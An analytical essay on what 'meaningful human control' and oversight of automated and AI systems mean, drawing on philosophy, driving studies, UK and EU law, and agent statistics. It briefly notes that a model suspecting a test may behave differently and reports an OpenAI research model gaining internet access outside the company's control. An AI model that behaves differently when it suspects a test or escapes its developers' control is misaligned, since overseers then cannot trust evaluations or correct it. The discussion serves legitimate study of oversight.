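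Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, use a thermometer to explain tracking. The mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does, so it tracks temperature alone. By the same reasoning, if a bank's system refuses more loans when money is short, but never changes a decision because somebody would lose her home if refused, it tracks the bank's finances and not the applicants' needs.

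Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe how tracing can fail in a car that can drive itself part of the time. The manufacturer knows the limits of the automation and of human attention, but makes drivers responsible through its terms and conditions. The driver accepts this responsibility but badly overestimates the car or her own ability to take over. Tracing fails because neither party has both the understanding and the responsibility.

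They also consider whose reasons should count. The psychologist John Michon divided driving into strategic, tactical and operational levels, much like the layers of Flemisch and colleagues. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think it is too undemanding to say that a driver controls a car if it responds to her on any of these levels, because someone who had chosen only the destination would count as in control while holding "very loose reins".

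Their alternative is a scale that runs from *proximal* reasons, which are close to the action, to *distal* ones. A car may steer right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, to go home, or to get an early night so that she works well the next day. Traffic planners, car designers and society have relevant reasons too, and road signs and traffic rules reflect many of them. A car could therefore do more of the driving and still be under more human control than before if it responded better to all these people's reasons.

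Responding to people's reasons, however, probably does not amount to being under their control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) describes the theory as basing control more on how closely a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons than on a causal link. A care home's heating system might keep every room at the temperature that is best for the resident, and accept no instructions. It would respond perfectly to the reasons that bear on the residents' comfort and health, but the residents would not control it.

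Veluwenkamp sharpens the difficulty by distinguishing motivating from normative reasons. A *motivating* reason is what moves somebody to act, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons, since those are the reasons the addict fails to act on.

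But a system that tracks normative reasons may have to overrule a mistaken overseer. If a resident with a high fever asked for a hotter room, the care home's heating would not raise the temperature. If it tracked her motivating reasons instead, it would heat the room as she asked, which would leave her with more control but protect her less.

Defenders of the theory can point out that the heating system meets the tracing condition because its designer understands it and is responsible for it. That puts the designer in control. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even when the person who lives with it or monitors it controls very little.

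### Drivers who felt in control

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested how this kind of control feels to drivers. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way country road. The drivers could steer but not brake or accelerate, and had to overtake nine slower vehicles with oncoming traffic.

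Each person drove once by hand and then eight times with an automated system that steered along a pre-recorded path. Four of those drives used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the system both applied forces to the wheel. The other four used traded control, in which a push above a small threshold gave the driver sole control of the steering, and the automation gradually took over again once she had stopped pushing for more than a second.

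On every automated drive, the recorded path at one point would take the car into the side of a motorcycle unless the driver steered away. The system gave no warning, but the researchers had told the drivers that the automation might fail and that they would need to intervene.

After each automated drive, participants answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 10, such as whether they had felt enough control, whether the car had understood their intentions, and whether they had felt responsible. Most of the questions came from four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived from tracking and tracing. One is that people should have the ability and authority to control whatever they are responsible for. The researchers also measured the forces on the wheel, the car's path, the drivers' reaction times and how close the car came to a collision.

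Four of the eight predicted differences in behaviour appeared. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failure, used less peak force, intervened more often and kept a larger time margin from the motorcycle. Reaction times differed by about 1.3 standard deviations, and time margins by about a third of a standard deviation. The time margin is the more reliable comparison, despite the smaller effect, because the researchers used different signals in the two modes to detect reactions and interventions. In exploratory comparisons, drivers also reported more control, safety and trust with shared control, but felt similarly responsible in both modes.

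The drivers' ratings matched their behaviour poorly. The data supported only one of the 15 links the researchers had predicted between the two: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. Contrary to another prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction may require a larger correction, which could feel more like being in control.

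The car's automation followed the same path whatever the driver intended, so the car could not have understood anyone. George and colleagues warn that drivers may feel in control when their ability to influence the outcome is limited. The automation also did not track the reason to avoid hitting the motorcyclist. Only the driver responded to that reason, so the driver and car together met the tracking condition only to the extent that she could notice the danger and turn the wheel in time. The larger margin suggests that shared control made this somewhat easier, although 24 people from one university are too few to show how drivers in general would fare.

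### Control gaps

On its own, the simulated car had what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a *control gap*. An agent has a control gap if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is not a moral agent, should at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want the concept of a control gap to replace that of a responsibility gap, which they consider incoherent because there can be no reason to blame someone if there is nobody to blame.

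They say an agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to a risk that is morally unacceptable for an agent of that type. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A sober, careful driver may have an accident without having a control gap, for example because the sun was in her eyes. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, since people forgive some human weaknesses that a machine need not have. Those who make a machine's operation possible, including designers, manufacturers and regulators, have the duty to close its control gap.

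Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a gap. Designers can make the machine a moral agent, if that is possible, give its operators meaningful human control, or add safety barriers. Regulators can restrict where and how the machine operates.

Barriers and restrictions work by reducing how much control the machine needs. If a regulator keeps drones away from built-up areas, a drone that goes astray will probably come down in a field. The risk may then be acceptable, although nobody can steer the drone any better than before. So a machine without a control gap is not necessarily under human control, since somebody may control where it flies without having any influence on what it does there.

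### An unwanted route

Suppose Miriam has to be at her mother's house by four o'clock and gives the address to her automated car. The navigation system picks a legal route that she does not want. How much control she has depends on the details, so it helps to compare three versions of the story.

In the first, *Shortcut*, the car suggests a narrow street that Miriam dislikes. It also shows her another route, but she accepts the narrow street because it is quicker. Neither she nor the software takes into account that children will be coming out of a primary school there when she arrives at ten to four.

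*Locked shortcut* is the same except that the car accepts only a destination, so Miriam cannot change the route. In *Detour*, the car again accepts only a destination, but the manufacturer keeps its cars away from schools when children are leaving, as the city requested. The car takes the ring road, and Miriam arrives at a quarter past four.

If each journey is typical of how the car behaves, the accounts give these answers:

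| Version | Goal-setting: is she in control of arriving by four? | Delegation: has she kept control of the route? | Tracking: does the route respond to the danger to the children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Locked shortcut | Yes | No | No |
| Detour | No | No | Yes |

On the goal-setting account, the two shortcut cases do not differ in control, because Miriam reliably arrives on time whether or not she has a say in the route. They would differ if her goal were to avoid the narrow street, which she can do only in *Shortcut*. On the delegation account, they differ whatever her goal is, because in *Shortcut* she could have taken the choice of route back from the car.

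Tracking is the only condition that *Detour* meets and the other cases do not. Miriam's dislike of narrow streets hardly counts as a moral reason, so the car can disregard it and still be under meaningful human control. For *Detour* to meet the tracing condition too, someone at the manufacturer or in the city government would have to understand how the cars apply the rule and accept responsibility for it.

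The middle column of the table comes closest to Dennett's definition and to what people usually mean when they ask whether Miriam controls the route. Whether she controls it is a separate question from whether the city does. In *Detour*, city officials control whether the manufacturer's cars pass the school, as long as the manufacturer does what they ask, while Miriam controls only where her car ends up.

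Once she knows that the ring road takes 25 minutes longer, she can leave 25 minutes earlier and reliably arrive before four. She then controls whether she arrives on time, but she still has no say in how the car gets there.

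## Whether human oversight of automated and AI systems is a form of control

If Miriam's car were an authorised self-driving vehicle in Britain, she would not legally be controlling it on any of her three journeys. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which creates a scheme for authorising such vehicles, defines control as control of a vehicle's motion, so choosing where to go does not count. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment is controlling it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Parliament evidently did not regard monitoring as a kind of control, since otherwise the Act would not have needed to mention it separately.

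Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), covers the "user-in-charge", who is in the vehicle and "in position to exercise control" of it but is not controlling it. With some exceptions, she commits no offence through the way the car drives. Dennett would say she has control if she can take the wheel whenever she likes, because he defines control as an ability. The Act concerns the exercise of that ability, so it is compatible with his definition.

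Frankfurt thought that a driver who was merely ready to intervene was guiding the car, which is harder to reconcile with the Act. But Frankfurt's driver was watching the road, and a user-in-charge need not be. Instead, the government can require her car to issue a "transition demand", which tells her to assume control by the end of a set period. As far as is practicable, she must be able to perceive the demand and have time to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends. The car must also deal safely with her never responding, so the scheme does not rely on her standby control to keep anyone safe.

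Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a journey with no user-in-charge counts as "overseen" if a licensed operator is subject to the government's requirements for it. The operator has general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them, but the journey would still be "overseen" at a moment when nobody at the company was watching. The word refers to a duty here and gives little indication of what anyone can do. A year after the Act became law, SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* noted that the Act's provisions were not yet in force.

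### The powers that EU law gives an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the article would cover the bank's lending system. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended to 27 July 2026, the word "control" appears in the binding text only in the phrase "border control".

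The article does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that the AI Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

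Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, will have to enable an overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What the overseer can do | What it contributes to control |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Noticing faults, which standby control requires |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine | Readiness to act on her own judgement, but no power over the system |
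| Interpret the output correctly | Noticing that a particular output is wrong |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | On-off control of its use, and control of particular outcomes |
| Intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state | Negative control of the process while it runs, and more if she can also redirect it |

The power to reverse an output comes closest to control of the process. The bank's reviewer can use it to turn Ana's refusal into a loan, provided that she reads Ana's case. Reversing single decisions can also reduce the total number of wrongful refusals. If the system wrongly refuses 50 sound applicants in a thousand and the reviewer reverses 30 of those refusals, 20 remain, as many as if the bank had chosen the setting with the lower error rate. But she has to find those 30 among all the refusals, whereas changing the setting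 takes a moment. Article 14 does not specifically give her the power to change it.

Reversing an output also works only while its effects can be undone. For example, a bank can approve a loan it refused the day before, but a doctor cannot take back a dose of radiation.

Some systems have to take further action before they can stop. A lending system can just stop making decisions, but a machine that is moving a patient has to set the patient down first. The overseer gives the command and the system carries it out, so the overseer's negative control is only as reliable as the system's stopping procedure.

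The clause on automation bias requires the least of a provider. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer with 72 seconds for each case may fully understand automation bias and still have time only to accept the system's decision.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 adds that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (Law enforcement and border authorities can be exempt.) Each checker, like each person at the two valves of Rescher's reservoir, can prevent action but cannot bring it about alone. Suppose that each confirms 10% of false matches and rejects 5% of true ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they will confirm only 1% of false matches,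 but they will also block almost 10% of true ones. The rule gives the pair more control over wrongful action and less over rightful action, which is sensible if a wrongful arrest is much worse than a missed suspect.

### "Humans must always retain control"

Politicians use "control" more freely than these laws do. In November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" for an agreement. The first is that AI does what we want, and that we can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

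This guardrail combines two senses of control, getting what one wants and standing ready to intervene. People could have either kind of control over an AI system without the other. The system might do what people want for years although nobody could stop it, or it might stop at once when told to but seldom do what anyone asked. The same release warns of AI systems that could "build themselves without human control", which seems to mean that no human would take part in developing them. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development.

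He also cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that the institute believes, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control them". The institute may have meant two separate abilities, or it may have been using a stock phrase. The difference hardly matters in a speech, but it would in a treaty, where one government might comply by requiring a stop button, another by testing whether models follow instructions and a third by keeping people in the research teams, and each could truthfully say that humans had retained control.

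### Oversight, teamwork and command

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, David Manheim and Aidan Homewood (2025) propose distinguishing control from oversight. They describe control as operational, meaning that it happens before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight consists either of policy and governance or of detecting failures afterwards, correcting them and creating incentives to do better. Under this distinction, Article 14's stop button is a means of control, although the article is titled "Human oversight", and a bank director who reads the quarterly figures is exercising oversight.

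This distinction is useful for a single decision but less clear for a process that repeats, because correcting one result can prevent the next failure. A thermostat, too, responds only to an error that has already occurred. If the director sees too many wrong refusals in the spring figures and has the setting changed for the summer, she is closing a feedback loop, though a slow one. Manheim and Homewood accept that oversight can prevent failures only through control. So the director may control the error rate over several years even if she only oversees this quarter's refusals.

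Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, think that supervisory control, the usual model of supervision, no longer fits. It divides tasks between human and machine in advance, and a small change in the surroundings can make that division wrong. It fits especially badly with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI agents, because people direct them through conversation, with all kinds of inputs, and cannot fully predict the outputs. Tsamados and colleagues therefore recommend human–machine teaming and describe control as the product of "collaborative agency".

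That is a fair description of a developer and a coding agent who together find a fault that neither would have found alone. But it describes what the team achieves, and a team can do well because one member defers to the other. If the agent is usually right and the developer has learnt to accept its suggestions, the code may improve while she has less influence over it. Gentry's claim that photographer and camera form one system likewise did not establish whether the photographer controls the lens.

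A third proposal, from military research, is that armed forces should speak of command instead of control. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make this case because they think the term "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and encourages micromanagement. They favour *mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose and the intended result and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. The United Nations' group of experts on autonomous weapons has also changed its wording, to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

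Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory allows a system to be under meaningful human control even when nobody directs its steps, so the charge of micromanagement does not apply to it. A better reason for the change is what "command" means to soldiers. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, gives command five elements: responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. It defines control more narrowly, as authority over part of what subordinate organisations do. Command in this sense is an office, so a general whose radio has failed is still in command of his troops and answerable for them, even though he can't direct them until someone repairs it.

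The word "command" can therefore identify who is responsible without implying that this person can determine what happens, but it can also hide how little they can do. Himmelreich's commander remains in command of the weapon throughout its mission but has no contact with it after launch. Mission command also depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the task, and Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet a number of its principles only in some contexts. Outside the army, "command" would also be confusing, because *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) lists "human-in-command" as one model of human oversight, alongside "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop".

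### What makes oversight effective

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when oversight works. They hold that a person is effective in overseeing a system if and only if she has:

- *causal power*, the ability to influence the system in ways that matter to her goals;
- *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences;
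- *self-control*, the ability to act on her own decisions and keep her attention on the task;
- *fitting intentions*, meaning intentions that suit her role.

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control cover roughly what standby control requires. Losing self-control can remove the other two as well, as when an overseer has a seizure. But nobody needs fitting intentions to control something. Suppose the bank's reviewer reads every refusal but reverses only those of people from her home town. She controls the refusals, yet she is not an effective overseer. Tsamados and colleagues build a similar standard into their definition of control, which is what operators do to ensure that an AI system performs well, safely, ethically and lawfully. That definition has the odd result that a fraudster whose AI system did exactly what he wanted would not be controlling it.

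Effective oversight therefore involves some control over the process, but a person can have control without overseeing effectively. The amount of control depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues note that some contexts require less causal power or knowledge than others, so the same conduct may be effective in one setting but not in another. For example, a weekly review of complaints can be enough to oversee a film recommendation system. Having the title of overseer does not imply control, since an employer can give it to someone who meets none of the four conditions.

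*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job. It recommends stimulating tasks, which help people stay attentive, and chances to master the work. Designers cannot prevent an overseer from having bad intentions, but a satisfying job may make good ones more likely. The paper also links causal power to overseers' sense that their contribution is meaningful. This link is weaker because people can feel that they matter when they have no effect, like the users who wrongly believed they had caught a falling ruler themselves.

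### Stopping an agent, and getting what one asked for

Recent figures on AI agents measure different kinds of control. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The ability to stop output is negative control. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the process, since it is quick for a bank but far too slow for a car.

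The 35-second delay begins only when somebody gives the order to stop. Suppose an agent changes one database record every two seconds, and its overseer needs five minutes to see that the changes are wrong. The agent has altered 150 records by the time she gives the order and may alter another 17 before it stops. An instant switch would prevent only those last 17 changes, and somebody would still have to restore the other 150 records. Noticing the fault a minute earlier would prevent 30 changes.

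Stopping an agent is easier than getting it to succeed. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

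On the goal-based definition of control, a researcher who hands over such a task and walks away is not in control of getting it done, since few people would call a 46% success rate reliable. She does better if she can recognise a good result and try again. If each attempt succeeds independently 46% of the time, four attempts produce at least one success about 91% of the time (1 − 0.54⁴ ≈ 0.91). But if the agent always completes the same 46% of tasks and always fails at the others, trying again doesn't help. A researcher who knows which tasks the agent can complete is then in control of finishing those, and can do the others herself.

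OpenAI's percentages are for agents working without help, so they do not measure what a researcher can achieve by correcting an agent halfway. They do show that the two kinds of control can be very unequal, since someone who can halt an agent at any time might still get the code she wanted only one time in four.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, seem to change how they oversee it as they gain experience. Anthropic (2026) found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Many have apparently stopped approving each step and instead watch for trouble. They may lose little control this way if they can undo a bad change, but they lose a good deal if the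 agent can delete a file that has no backup.

Users who approve each step do not necessarily have more control. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Suppose 2% of requests are harmful. A careful user rejects all of these, plus another 5% of requests because she prefers a different solution. A careless user rejects 7% at random, and so lets through about 93% of the harmful requests. Both users approve 93% of requests, so the approval rate does not show whether a user is careful.

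The agent's own record has limits as evidence too, because a model that suspects a test gives weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

### Responsibility and false assurance

One reason to call oversight a form of control is that doing so keeps responsibility with people. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that an AI system's actions must be traceable to human beings, and that accountability breaks down if people give up control entirely. If a bank describes its reviewer as controlling the refusals, it can hardly say afterwards that the computer made the decision. The description may also encourage her to read the cases, because she knows she will have to answer for them.

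The law can assign responsibility without describing anyone as in control. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. This responsibility does not depend on the entity controlling the vehicle's motion. Similarly, many legal systems make dog owners liable for their dogs' bites even if the owners could not have prevented them.

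Describing the human's role as "control" can also lead people to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system she had little control over fails, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision. After the Uber crash, Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly responsible, since she could have watched the road instead of her phone. But Uber had designed the system and her job, and the claim that a human was in control drew attention away from both.

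Overseers seem to notice whether they have a meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system whose drone crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. If a company wants its overseers to feel responsible, giving them a real choice looks more promising than describing their role in grander terms.

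The other objection is that calling oversight control makes people feel safer than they are. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert, Walter, who complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking at its work. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, made a stronger version of this argument in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. The evidence suggested to Green that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms. Green proposed that an agency should first have to show that its oversight works.

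False assurance seems the more serious danger, because people can be kept responsible in other ways, while the mistaken belief that an overseer is in control may keep anyone from adding another safeguard. This concern does not count against using the word "control" where a test, such as the one with invented refusals, has shown that the overseer can exercise it.

If a bank admitted that its overseers control nothing, its regulator could hold it responsible for using a system that no one was able to correct. This is a reply to defenders of the broader usage, who might worry that such an admission could let an organisation escape blame.

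### What "loss of control" presupposes

People can lose control of an AI system only if they had it in the first place. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin and colleagues complain that most writing on the subject never explains what control is or what exactly people would lose. They quote a definition by Somani and colleagues, which covers situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. If that is a *loss* of control, the oversight must have constrained the system before. A reviewer who stops reading refusals before letting them through loses control at that point, if she ever had it, rather than a year later when a bad one becomes final.

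Chin and colleagues also mention an argument by Lee that humans never had control of AI and so cannot lose it. This is true in some respects, since no user has ever chosen every word a language model writes. But a company that can switch off its AI system today may depend on it so heavily in five years that switching it off would bankrupt the company, which would then have lost an ability it once had.

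Even if nobody ever controlled an AI system, people may have controlled the process it takes over. Suppose the managers of a port used to schedule the ships themselves and then install a system whose schedules they cannot understand or change. They have lost control of the schedule, although they never controlled the system. Chin and colleagues distinguish losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in the ways people want, and note that writers often assume the first leads to the second without explaining how.

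They add that control is relative to who has it and at what level, so people can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. This happened at OpenAI in September 2026, when a research model gained limited internet access. For a time, OpenAI did not control whether that model was online, but it could still stop training its most capable models, and it paused their training and evaluation until 1 October.

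"Loss" also suggests that having control was good. The philosopher Sven Nyholm disputes that control is good in general. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not, and he thinks some forms of control over AI might not be good either. Vacek replies that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI. Both positions require specifying which kind of control is meant, since someone might welcome losing the power to dictate a system's every step and still want to be able to stop it.

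Burnham's demand that humans "always retain control" similarly presupposes that they already have it. A user has some control if she can stop her agent in time and knows when to do so. An overseer who has no time to read the cases in front of her has no control to retain, and keeping her in the job would not give her any.
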